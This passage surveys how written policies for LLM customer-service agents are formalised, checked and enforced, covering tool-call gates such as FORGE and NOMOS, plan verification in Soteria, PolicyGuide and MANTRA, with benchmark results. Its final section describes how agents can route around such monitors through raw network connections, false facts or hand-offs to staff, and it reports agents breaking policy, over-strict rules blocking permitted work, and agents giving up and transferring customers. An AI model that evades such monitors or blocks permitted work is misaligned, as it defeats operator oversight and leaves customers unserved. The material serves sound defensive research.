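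Norm sets that experts write by hand also contain defects. Feng and colleagues found 62 issues in the 233 SLEEC rules from their nine case studies. Their software looks for conflicts, redundancy, and rule sets that are too restrictive for the system to do its job or too weak to address a stated concern. An earlier tool compared only two rules at a time, so it could miss a conflict that arises only when three rules apply together.

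Fallbacks can hide a conflict. Suppose the airline's fraud department adds the rule `when RefundApproved and fraudReview then not RefundPaid within 10 days`. The airline can then never pay a refund under review by the seven-day deadline. But the SLEEC version of N3 allows notifying a supervisor as an alternative to payment, so the airline can still obey both rules and a consistency check reports no conflict. The check detects the conflict only if the airline has also written the deadline as a rule without a fallback.

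### Cedar's analyser

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents an open-source tool that translates Cedar policies into formulas for a solver. The tool checks a policy set for permits that are redundant with another permit, permits with contradictory conditions, permits that a `forbid` completely overrides, and actions for which the set denies every request. It can also compare two policy sets and report whether they are equivalent, one is more permissive, or each allows something that the other denies.

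In an example from AWS, a photo-sharing site lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this policy into three simpler ones that let owners view their photos, let everyone view images, and forbid viewing private files. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool reports that it is less permissive, because the `forbid` also stops owners from viewing their private photos. Moving the restriction into an `unless` clause in the policy that lets everyone view images makes the two versions equivalent.

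Ordinary tests would find this mistake only if someone thought of trying an owner with a private photo. The solver covers every request that the schema allows. The tool's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the translation into formulas is correct. So if the tool confirms a property, that property holds for all these requests, and if the tool reports a failure, at least one request causes it. The design paper *Cedar* (2024) explains that the language's designers chose its features to make this analysis possible.

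The guarantee covers only single requests, which is a serious limitation for agents. Mondl and colleagues describe Cedar as stateless, meaning that it keeps no record of earlier requests. For example, a policy might allow the agent to look up a customer only after authenticating them, even though the agent authenticates customers by looking them up. The analyser would find that the policy allows a lookup for an authenticated customer, but it could not detect that the agent can never authenticate one.

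A missing fact can also disable a prohibition. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the evaluator ignores a policy that produces an error. If a programming mistake left out the fact `flights_differ`, the evaluator would ignore the `forbid` for N1, and the general permit would allow the change. Cedar's validator can catch some of these mistakes by comparing a policy with the schema, but the program that supplies the facts must also follow the schema.

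### Settling conflicts by priority

A solver can find a conflict but cannot decide which rule should win. In a defeasible logic, the author ranks the rules:

- r1: basic_economy ⇒ F(change_flights)
- r2: cancelled_by_airline ⇒ P(change_flights)
- r2 > r1

The arrow ⇒ means that the conclusion normally follows. Only r1 applies to most basic economy bookings, so the change is forbidden. If the airline has cancelled the flight, both rules apply and r2 overrides r1. Without the ranking, a cautious defeasible logic would draw neither conclusion, and the program would need a default.

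The airline could add r3, refunded ⇒ F(change_flights), with r3 > r2, so that passengers can't accept a refund and also rebook. A refunded passenger on a cancelled flight is then forbidden to change flights. The airline doesn't have to rank r1 against r3, because they never conflict. The ranking must not be circular, which a program can easily check.

When two rules conflict, lawyers often prefer the more specific rule, the later one or the one from the higher authority. These principles can also conflict, for example when a new general rule contradicts an old exception, and then someone at the airline has to decide which rule applies.

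Cedar has only one fixed priority, `forbid` over `permit`, which Palumbo and colleagues also use for their Datalog policies. A separate permit for cancelled flights would therefore not help basic economy passengers, and the airline has to write the exception into N1:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"update_reservation_flights", resource)
when { resource.cabin == "basic_economy" && context.flights_differ }
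unless { resource.cancelled_by_airline };
```

If exceptions are written into the prohibition itself, no permit elsewhere can weaken it, so an auditor can read it without searching other policies for exceptions. But the prohibition grows with every exception. Feng and colleagues similarly turn each "unless" in a SLEEC rule into an extra condition on the rule before checking it, so the solver doesn't need to handle priorities.

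### How NOMOS compiles and checks a policy

*NOMOS* combines LLM translation with checks simple enough to run without a solver. Its output controls a gate, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. Each rule has five parts:

(id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The type is either FORBIDDEN, which blocks the listed tools while the predicate is true, or PRECONDITION, which blocks them until it is true. The clause is the sentence from the policy. N1 is a FORBIDDEN rule with the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`, and N2 is a PRECONDITION with the predicate `user_confirmed`. The types differ when a fact is missing. N1 allows the change if the gate has no record of the cabin, but N2 blocks it if the gate has no record of a "yes". The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for confirmation and authorization.

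The compiler works in four passes:

- PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
- EXTRACT has a language model propose candidate rules. The model can only say when to block a call, using conditions from a fixed list, and ordinary code works out the rule's type. The model does this five times.
- RESOLVE checks and repairs each candidate, and a majority vote removes those that appeared in too few of the five attempts.
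- MATERIALIZE writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

Only EXTRACT uses a language model. A person has to prepare the list of conditions and two tables. The Enable table shows which tools can clear a condition, meaning that they can stop it from blocking calls. The Reads table shows which arguments the condition depends on. RESOLVE takes these steps for each candidate:

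1. Look up the condition, and reject the candidate if the condition is not on the list.
2. Reject the candidate if only certain tools can clear the condition and the agent has none of them.
3. Keep only tools that exist. A candidate that names all tools with the wildcard `*` survives only if its condition can apply to everything.
4. If the rule requires confirmation, remove tools that only read data.
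5. Remove tools that lack the argument that the condition reads.
6. Remove tools that can clear the condition.
7. Reject the candidate if no tools are left.

Step 6 fixes the rule that blocks the tools that can clear its condition. If T is the set of blocked tools and π is the condition, the step replaces T with T \ Enable(π), so the rule blocks only the tools in T that cannot clear π.

The researchers tested the compiler on the airline and retail versions of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Under the retail policy, the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `find_user_id_by_email`, the agent's only means of authenticating anyone, so the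 agent could never have looked up or changed an order.

Both tools are in the Enable table for authentication, so step 6 removed them. The final rule blocks ten other tools until one of the two has found the customer. Four of the 53 retail candidates had this defect.

| Result | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: blocked a tool needed to clear the condition | 0 | 4 |
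| Repaired: required confirmation for reading data | 5 | 0 |
| Repaired or rejected: tool lacked the argument | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected: no available tool could clear the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: wildcard too broad | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
| Rejected: too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Final rules | 10 | 5 |

The model translated the same clauses five times, so most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules, and from 53 to 5, comes from merging duplicates. None of the candidates referred to a nonexistent tool.

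A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline tools read an argument that the tool in question didn't have. Another rule required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, although none of them can authenticate a customer. The gate, which repeats most of the checks when it loads a rule file, dropped this rule.

The researchers also switched the checks off on a new set of candidates. Without any checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. With all the checks on, every rule could work, but this is nearly true by definition because the researchers' criteria for a working rule match three of the checks. The number of defective rules without checks is more informative. Switching off only the majority vote added one rule in each domain, and both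 added rules could work.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still refuse calls that the policy allows. *NOMOS* therefore replays the rules on recorded runs of an agent without a gate. For each combination of rule and tool, it measures the share of calls the rule would have refused in runs where the agent completed the task, and flags the combination for repair if that share is 90% or more.

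The replay exposed a bad rule compiled from a telecom policy that the researchers used during development. The policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition also correctly restricted the tool for reactivating a phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool. Deleting the whole rule would have removed that protection too.

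The replay flagged nothing in the airline or retail rules. The highest refusal rate was for N2 on new airline bookings, where it would have refused 5 of 6 calls. One more refusal would have crossed the 90% threshold. The researchers set this threshold with the telecom rule in mind, and that is the only bad rule the test has caught. It is therefore too early to say how well the test would work on other policies. The replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

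### Effect on violations

To measure compliance, the researchers wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, and applied them to runs with and without the gate. They counted only tool calls that change the records. The agent was a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which also did the translation.

| Domain | Gate | Calls | Violations | Share | Share if one "yes" covers a list |
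|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The last two columns use different readings of N2. The gate enforces the stricter one, under which each "yes" covers only one change. Airline calls fell from 353 to 116, but calls that comply under this reading fell only from 119 to 113, so the drop looks harmless under the stricter reading. If one "yes" covers every change on a list, about 223 of the original calls were compliant, and the gate stopped many changes that the policy allowed. An airline that prefers this looser reading would need a different rule for N2.

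A failed call also uses up the confirmation. In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first call failed because of a data format error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked the second call. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it told the customer about a system restriction and transferred the case to a human.

Most of the remaining violations came from gaps in the compiled rules. All three airline violations were about baggage charges. In retail, 21 of the 40 violations fell under two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. Most of the 14 confirmation violations involved an address-changing tool that the confirmation rule did not cover.

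The results depend on the measuring rules, which the same researchers wrote. As a check, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 calls, and it agreed with the rules on about half. The researchers attribute 43 of the 77 disagreements to interpretation, 30 to errors by Claude and three to gaps in the rules. One is unresolved. They then added two retail rules, which raised the retail share with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The measuring rules test only part of N2, because they don't check whether the agent listed the details before asking for a "yes".

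In a second airline test, Llama-3.3-70B used the same compiled rules, and violations fell from 359 of 413 calls to 2 of 28. Gemma and Llama are both much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may break fewer rules without a gate, so the absolute reduction could be smaller for them.

### Effect on useful work

Gemma completed 39.2% of airline attempts without the gate and 47.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of tasks it completed on every repeated attempt rose more clearly, for example from 23.0% to 37.0% for three attempts. Forbidden changes leave the database in the wrong state, so many of them already count as failures in the benchmark, and blocking them gives the agent another opportunity to complete the task. In retail, the completion rate fell slightly from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be due to chance.

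The costs were higher on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office and banking tasks. It has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. These are the shares of ordinary tasks that the agent completed:

| Domain | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

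The travel and banking differences could be chance, but the other two are too large for that. In Slack, the rules allow the agent to open links and write to people or channels only if the user has named them. If a user asks for a summary of the article that Bob posted, the agent has to open a link from Bob's message, and the gate blocks it. A rule that seems sensibly cautious can therefore prevent most of the agent's work, even though it contains no contradiction and doesn't block its own remedy.

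Replacing the gate with a language model that reads the conversation before each change gave similar success rates on the airline tasks. The language model added 347 model calls over 250 conversations and increased the average duration by 74%, while the gate takes microseconds per decision. The compiled rules are public but the compiler and the gate are not, which limits how far others can verify the results.

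### What the checks miss

RESOLVE checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so two rules can each pass and still block each other. For example, one rule could require the agent to look up a reservation before authenticating the customer, and another could require authentication before the lookup. Each rule passes because it doesn't block the tool that clears its own condition, but together they prevent the agent from doing either action. The researchers built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and the gate loaded it without a warning.

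The Enable table already contains most of the information needed to find such deadlocks. A program could start with the tools the agent can use immediately, work out which conditions they clear, add the tools this unblocks, and repeat until nothing changes. Any tool it never reaches is deadlocked. This would still need only set operations.

The compiled form of N1 passes every check because its condition is on the list, its tool exists and has the right argument, and it contradicts no other rule. But it blocks every call to `update_reservation_flights` for a basic economy booking, including the cabin changes that the policy permits. It would refuse Ivan Rossi's upgrade to economy, so the question of whether he could then change his flight would never arise.

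The researchers found this by examining refusals in the replayed runs. In 15 cases, the compiled N1 had refused a change that affected only the cabin. Four of these changes were permissible, and the other 11 had faults unrelated to N1, such as how the agent had presented the price. The replay test did not flag the rule because the gate would have refused 31 of 43 calls to this tool (72.1%), mostly for lack of confirmation.

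The hand-written measuring rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the compiled rules with them could not have revealed it. A test case written by someone who knows the policy, such as a passenger who upgrades and keeps the same flights, would have exposed it before deployment. Fixing the rule would require a person to add a condition such as `flights_differ` to the list. Ten of the 234 airline violations without the gate are cabin-only changes that broke no other measuring rule. Leaving these out lowers the share from 66.3% to 63.5%, so the main result hardly changes.

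The checks also miss policy clauses that never became rules. The compiler produced candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy.

### Explaining conflicts to non-specialists

The people who know what a policy should say often can't read the output of the checking software. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain conflicts between SLEEC rules. In one example, two rules tell a care robot what to do when a user falls:

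```
R1 when DetectUserFallen then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
   unless emergencyLevel > L4 then CallEmergencySupport
R2 when DetectUserFallen and emergencyLevel < L2
   then not CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

At the lowest emergency level, R1 requires a call within two minutes and R2 forbids it. The existing SLEEC tool uses a model checker, a program that explores all the states a system can reach. The model checker finds the conflict but reports it like this:

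```
<DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1, emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock>
```

Each `tock` is one unit of time. The output shows a fall at level 1 followed by time passing, but it doesn't include the two rules or the reason the robot is stuck.

SLEEC-LLM gives a language model this output together with the rules, their formal meaning and a plain-English description of the robot. Following a template, the language model names the conflicting rules, describes a scenario in which they conflict, identifies the type of error and suggests two possible repairs with reasons. The expert edits the rules and runs the model checker again. The model checker, rather than the language model, determines whether a conflict exists, so a suggested repair that leaves the conflict in place fails the next check.

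The developers tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four rules that contained deliberate errors. One group started with the healthcare robot and the other with a forest-monitoring drone, both with the language model's help. The groups then swapped and worked without the model.

| Rule set | Help | Rules repaired | Time | Attempts |
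|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Drone | Language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| Robot | None | 2 of 4 | Time ran out | 6 |
| Drone | None | 2 of 4 | Time ran out | 8 |

The developers report that the average time and average number of attempts per error both fell by 63%. This is weak evidence because there were only two groups. Both groups used the language model first, so they may have been tired by the second task, but they had also had some practice. Participants found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

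The study did not measure whether the repaired rules matched what the experts wanted. For example, deleting R1 would remove the conflict and let the rules pass the model checker, but no rule would then require the robot to call for help after a fall.

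## Placing formal norms around an LLM agent

A rule set that has passed its checks has no effect until part of the running system applies it. The airline can put a norm in the agent's prompt, have a second model judge each action, check the agent's plan before the agent carries it out, or install a gate that evaluates every tool call.

### Four places for a norm

| Place | Information available | What it can stop | Cost | Same verdict every time? |
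|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Policy text and conversation | Nothing | A longer prompt | No |
| Second model | Policy text, proposed action and often the conversation | Any action sent to it | Another model call per check | No |
| Verified plan | Every branch of the plan, before the first call | A bad plan, but not departures from a good one | Planning calls and formal norms | Yes for a given plan, but the agent may plan differently next time |
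| Gate | The proposed call and the recorded facts | Any call that passes through it | Usually under a millisecond per call, and formal norms | Yes, given the same facts |

Only the plan check and the gate need formal norms. An airline can combine all four. A system with a gate normally keeps the policy in the prompt too. If N1 were only in the gate, the agent would offer a basic economy passenger several new flights, let them pick one, and discover the restriction only when the gate blocked the call.

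### How FORGE decides on a tool call

FORGE, a gate that Palumbo and colleagues first circulated in February 2026 as PCAS, records a run as a graph of events. An event is a message, a tool call or a tool result, and an edge leads from one event to another that may depend on it. For example, a model's message depends on every message in the history the model received, and a tool result depends on the call that produced it.

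An ordinary log lists events by time, which can mislead when several agents work at once. One agent's approval may appear just before another agent's unrelated request, but the graph has no path connecting the two.

Policies are Datalog rules about these events. Because rules can refer to themselves, they can follow a dependency through any number of steps. Suppose the airline's agent reads a passenger's medical note, summarises it, and puts the summary in an email to a hotel. Two rules are enough to mark the email as containing sensitive data:

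```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), HasSecret(e').
```

The first rule marks the note, and the second marks everything that depends on a marked event.

Before each action, the policy engine derives every conclusion that follows from the rules and the facts. If it derives `Deny`, FORGE blocks the action, even if it also derives `Allow`. If it derives `Allow` but not `Deny`, the action goes ahead. If it derives neither, a default chosen by the operator applies. An airline that writes only prohibitions needs "allow" as the default, while one that wants to approve each kind of action explicitly needs "deny".

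### One call under N2

Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline policy of τ²-bench into several dozen rules. They require confirmation for every function that changes a booking. For flight changes, the rule has this form:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "update_reservation_flights"), not UserConfirmed().
```

Suppose a customer with an economy ticket asks for a later flight, and the agent finds one at 11 a.m. and immediately calls the function.

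1. FORGE suspends the call and identifies the message in which the agent issued it.
2. The monitor waits until its copy of the graph contains everything that this message depends on. Otherwise it could miss a "yes" that had only just arrived.
3. It collects facts about the call and its arguments, about the identity and roles of whoever the agent is acting for, and about the earlier events.
4. The policy engine finds no confirmation, so `not UserConfirmed()` is true and it derives `Deny`.
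5. The booking function never runs, and the agent receives a refusal message.

The agent can then list the details and ask the customer to confirm. The customer's "yes" becomes a new event, and the rule no longer blocks the call when the agent repeats it.

Natural language is an input to this process when someone translates the policy and when a program turns the customer's words into the fact `UserConfirmed`. The refusal message to the agent and the agent's reply to the customer are natural-language outputs. The wording of the refusal matters because the agent has to work out its next step from it. FORGE's messages name the blocked action, give the reason and can suggest a remedy. For N2, a useful message would be "Blocked: the customer has not confirmed this change. List the new flights and the price, then ask for a yes." A bare "not permitted" could lead the agent to give up, as it did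 in one of the NOMOS runs.

The airline rule accepts a confirmation anywhere in the earlier conversation and does not tie it to a particular booking. This is the loosest reading of N2, in which one "yes" per conversation is enough, so a customer who confirmed an extra bag has also confirmed the 11 a.m. flight. The stricter retail rules let an earlier confirmation carry over only if the agent's proposal matches the arguments of the call and concerns the same order. The graph links each customer message to the message before it, so the airline could write a similar rule.

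### The guarantee and its two conditions

If the policy derives a denial for an action, FORGE guarantees that the action never takes place. The guarantee holds under two conditions:

- Complete mediation: the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect.
- Faithful observation: the facts supplied to the policy correctly describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities that the rules refer to.

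Given these conditions, the guarantee follows almost immediately from the design. Meeting them is the hard part, and depends on the software around the agent. If edges are missing from the graph, the rules apply to only part of the history, so FORGE errs on the side of recording too many dependencies, which can cause unnecessary refusals.

The guarantee holds for any model, but FORGE enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. With the loose version of N2, for example, FORGE guarantees only that the customer said "yes" to something.

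### Results with and without FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times per task with the gate and four times without it. The agents had the policy in their prompts in both cases. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent completed the task and the number of tasks in which the gate blocked at least one call.

| Model | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Tasks with a block | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate | Tasks with a block |
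|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 12 of 50 | 88.4% | 89.0% | 17 of 114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 19 of 50 | 82.9% | 86.0% | 40 of 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 2 of 50 | 87.5% | 87.3% | 15 of 114 |
| Mean | 74.7% | 81.5% | | 86.3% | 87.4% | |

The retail gain is small enough to be due to chance. In the airline domain, the improvement came from tasks where the gate intervened, whose completion rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other tasks, the rate was 84.8% with and without the gate. Agents usually recovered from a refusal, completing the task in 52 of the 68 airline runs with a blocked call.

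The gate blocked 93 airline calls in 600 runs. The largest groups were attempts to cancel ineligible bookings (42) and to add bags the customer had not asked for (22). N1 accounted for three. None of the reported airline blocks was for a missing confirmation, whereas the retail rules blocked 27 calls for that reason. The loose airline rule probably explains part of this difference, since almost any earlier "yes" satisfies it.

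The benchmark's scores missed some violations. In 17 of the 1,368 retail runs without the gate, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, and 13 of these runs received full marks. The gate doesn't seem to make agents more careful in general. The policy allows only one tool call at a time, but neither FORGE's rules nor the benchmark's scoring covers this clause. Among airline turns with tool calls, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% without the gate and 34.0% with it.

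The gate itself adds little delay. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds including communication. Airline runs took an average of 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1 and cost an average of $0.266 instead of $0.257.

A second test used a pharmacovigilance system, in which five agents assess whether a type of drug is linked to a health outcome. One agent retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must get a supervisor's approval before doing so in each new session. Without FORGE's gate to enforce this rule, GPT-4.1 agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 runs. With the gate they made none, because FORGE blocked 40 attempts and the agents then obtained approval. All 30 answers were correct, with and without the gate. The gate's refusals and the agents' retries increased the average run's duration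 from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and its cost from $0.059 to $0.071.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

A gate checks one call at a time, so an agent can reach a point where every useful next step is forbidden. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid this by having the agent write a plan and verifying it before any function runs.

A Soteria plan is a short program made up of states. In each state, the agent can call a function and then move to another state, depending on the result. In one example, a plan for cancelling a reservation looks up the booking, calculates how long ago the customer made it, and cancels if this was within 24 hours. The policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown any of the flights:

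∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ same reservation ∧ result = true

Every cancellation c must come after a check c′ of the same reservation that had a positive result. The symbol ≺ means "happens before". The plan contains no such check, so the verifier rejects it and returns the broken rule to the model, which has eight more attempts.

The verifier, Dafny, checks whether every call has valid arguments, whether the plan can always reach an end state, and whether every path through the plan satisfies the policy. Plans may not contain loops, but they can reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. In an airline test, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not.

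A plan can also include duties that a gate cannot enforce by refusing calls. One rule from He and colleagues requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The write itself does not break the rule, but a plan that omits the later read fails the check.

During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but can depart from it. Soteria therefore also has a gate that checks each call against the same rules. If verification fails, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan, and the gate still applies.

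He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives on 207 tasks: stating the policy only in the prompt; NeMo Guardrails, in which a second model judges each call; Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec; and Agent Behavioral Contracts, another monitor based on formal conditions. These are the results for two of the four models on 50 airline tasks. "Clean success" means the agent completed the task without a violation.

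| Protection | GPT-5.4-mini: clean success | Violations | Cost per task | Claude Opus 4.6: clean success | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 34% | 29 | $0.031 | 52% | 11 | $0.318 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 40% | 23 | $0.036 | 54% | 11 | $0.332 |
| AgentSpec | 50% | 8 | $0.032 | 56% | 7 | $0.344 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 48% | 5 | $0.033 | 50% | 8 | $0.334 |
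| Soteria | 60% | 0 | $0.125 | 88% | 0 | $0.796 |

Soteria had no violations with any model on any of the three benchmarks. This result is less impressive because He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the gate enforces. It also depended on the gate, since GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the airline tasks with verified plans but no gate.

The plans seem to help mainly by getting agents to act. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without protection often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It called the required function in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% with Soteria, which also raised its clean success rate from 46.5% to 90.4%. The benefit is less certain for weaker models. Over five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and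 AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also adds a lot of overhead in conversations because the agent makes a new plan at every turn.

Writing the formal rules took a few hours per benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking a language model's draft. This produced 24 formulas for the airline. The researchers later corrected some and added others while examining the results.

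None of the 24 formulas requires the customer's confirmation. Soteria's trace contains only tool calls, their arguments and their results, so a run can count as fully compliant even if the agent never asked the customer anything. N2 would need the customer's answer as an additional fact.

Soteria's formulas include N1, but its version differs from FORGE's. Soteria's formula accepts a call on a basic economy ticket whenever the call also changes the cabin, so Ivan Rossi could upgrade and move to another flight in one call. FORGE's rule blocks that call because the flights change while the ticket is still basic economy. It would probably allow him to upgrade first and change the flight in a second call. The two gates would therefore treat the same customer differently, even though both would enforce "N1" without exception.

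### Guidance over a whole workflow

Some procedures are mostly conversation. In the telecom version of τ²-bench, the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone, and check whether it worked. The agent could skip the diagnosis without making any call that a gate would examine.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, describe this limit precisely. Let D be the set of all points at which an agent could first depart from the required procedure, and C the subset of those points at which a verifier checks the agent's next step before it happens. Their theorem is that a perfect verifier with binding verdicts can keep every run on procedure if and only if

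C = D

A verifier that checks every such point stops every first departure. If it skips a point, the agent can depart there, and no later step can undo a mistake in the order of events. A gate on tool calls is therefore sufficient only if every first departure is a tool call. This is true of N1 and N2, which the agent breaks by making a call, even though N2's condition concerns the conversation. But the agent needs no tool call to break an instruction to diagnose a fault before suggesting a repair.

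PolicyGuide turns the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. After each customer message, a language model reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent has not completed, and tells the agent what to do next. Ordinary code stores the current position in the graph for each customer request. The verifier accepts a fact such as eligibility only from a tool result, but accepts the customer's choices and consent from their messages.

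The following table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed on all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same group, uses a language model to check each call that would change a record.

| Protection | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The telecom result fits the theorem, since checking calls barely helped while guidance before each reply tripled the score. The retail differences are not statistically significant. To test whether the agents also followed the procedure, two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of events in 40 telecom tasks. Agents completed the task in the right order in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 17.5% with the prompt alone.

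Giving the agent the graph in its prompt, without the separate verifier, was much less effective. This raised the score from 25.0% to 32.5% on the 40 telecom tasks but lowered it from 57.5% to 35.0% on 40 retail tasks. A precise description of the procedure was evidently not enough to make the agent follow it.

PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, far more than a gate, and its verdicts can vary because a language model produces them. It is also only advisory, because it intercepts just the first unauthorised change after each customer message. If the agent ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call, the change goes through. So PolicyGuide is better suited to guiding an agent through a long procedure than to enforcing N1.

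### Whether better models gain less

In FORGE's airline test, GPT-5.2 scored lowest without the gate and gained 14.5 points with it. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.5 points, and Gemini, which started highest, gained nothing. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern on airline tasks, where PolicyGuide raised GPT-5.4's score by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started highest, gained only 6 and did just as well with PolicyGuard as with PolicyGuide. A model that attempts fewer violations gives the gate less to correct, so the gain in completed tasks should shrink as models improve.

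Later models still commit some violations in tests. Without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations on He and colleagues' airline tasks, while the three smaller models committed 25 to 29. On the retail tasks it committed 17, within the smaller models' range of 13 to 25. It also gained more from Soteria than they did, apparently because it could use a plan better.

The sizes of these gains are hard to compare because agents without protection performed very differently from study to study, so a large gain may partly reflect a weak starting point. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% of retail attempts in FORGE's test, while the newer Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% in Soteria's. He and colleagues set the models to low reasoning effort where possible and had the same model play the customer. Palumbo and colleagues changed the simulated customer's instructions so that it would not end conversations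 too early. They also left out the telecom tasks because the best published score already exceeded 98%. In Kang and colleagues' test, however, GPT-5.4 completed only 38.4% of telecom attempts without guidance.

The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so the results do not show how much the strongest models of late 2026 would gain. An airline may still want a gate for a model that almost never breaks N1, because rare violations add up over many bookings.

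### Measuring compliance separately

If the airline counts violations using the same rules its gate enforces, it will miss every mistake in those rules. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates separate tests from a written manual and a list of the agent's functions. Its benchmark has 285 tasks in six domains, with manuals of more than 50 pages.

One manual covers the purchase of office hardware. In one task, an employee wants a particular monitor that is in stock. The agent should check the inventory and then assign someone to collect the monitor, so the test, which is ordinary code, fails any trace that contains a purchase order or lacks these two steps in the right order.

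A language model writes the checks, so they may be wrong. MANTRA therefore has a model separately describe which actions the manual allows in each situation. A solver then searches for short traces on which the checks and the description give different results. If a trace passes all the checks but violates the description, the checks may be too weak or the description too strict. If a trace fits the description but fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict or the description too loose. The system uses these traces to repair both, and refers the problem to a person only if the repair fails.

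The checks and the description can still contain the same misreading of the manual. The checks also refer only to tool calls, so they could not detect a change made without confirmation unless the customer confirmed through a function. An airline could use them to find violations of N1 that its gate lets through, but it would need to examine the conversations to find violations of N2.

### How enforcement can fail

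The gate can receive false facts because it relies on a program that reads customers' messages to determine whether they asked for a bag or confirmed a change. Kang and colleagues criticise FORGE's earlier version for reducing conversation to simple predicates or keyword matching. A program that looked for the word "bag" would treat "I have no bags" as a request for one, and the gate would allow the charge. A language model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but its readings can vary. The facts can also be incomplete. If one function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may evaluate a call before it has recorded everything that led to it.

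An action can also bypass the gate. FORGE intercepts tool calls in the agent frameworks it supports and requests made through two common web libraries, but it does not intercept raw network connections. An airline agent with thirteen functions is fairly easy to cover, but an agent that can run any command on a computer is much harder because it can produce the same effect in many ways. Even the airline agent can transfer a customer to an employee, who may then change the flight in a different system.

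Rules that are too strict prevent useful work, as the NOMOS rules for Slack did. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which checks calls with code compiled from the policy. The agent's success rate rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on airline tasks where it had to refuse something, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks that required a permitted change. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar drop on AgentDojo. With one of FORGE's policies, which checks where the arguments of each call came from, GPT-4o completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% without the gate. A stricter policy, which blocked any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted text, reduced this to 33.2%. An airline should therefore test its gate on requests the agent should grant as well as those it should refuse.

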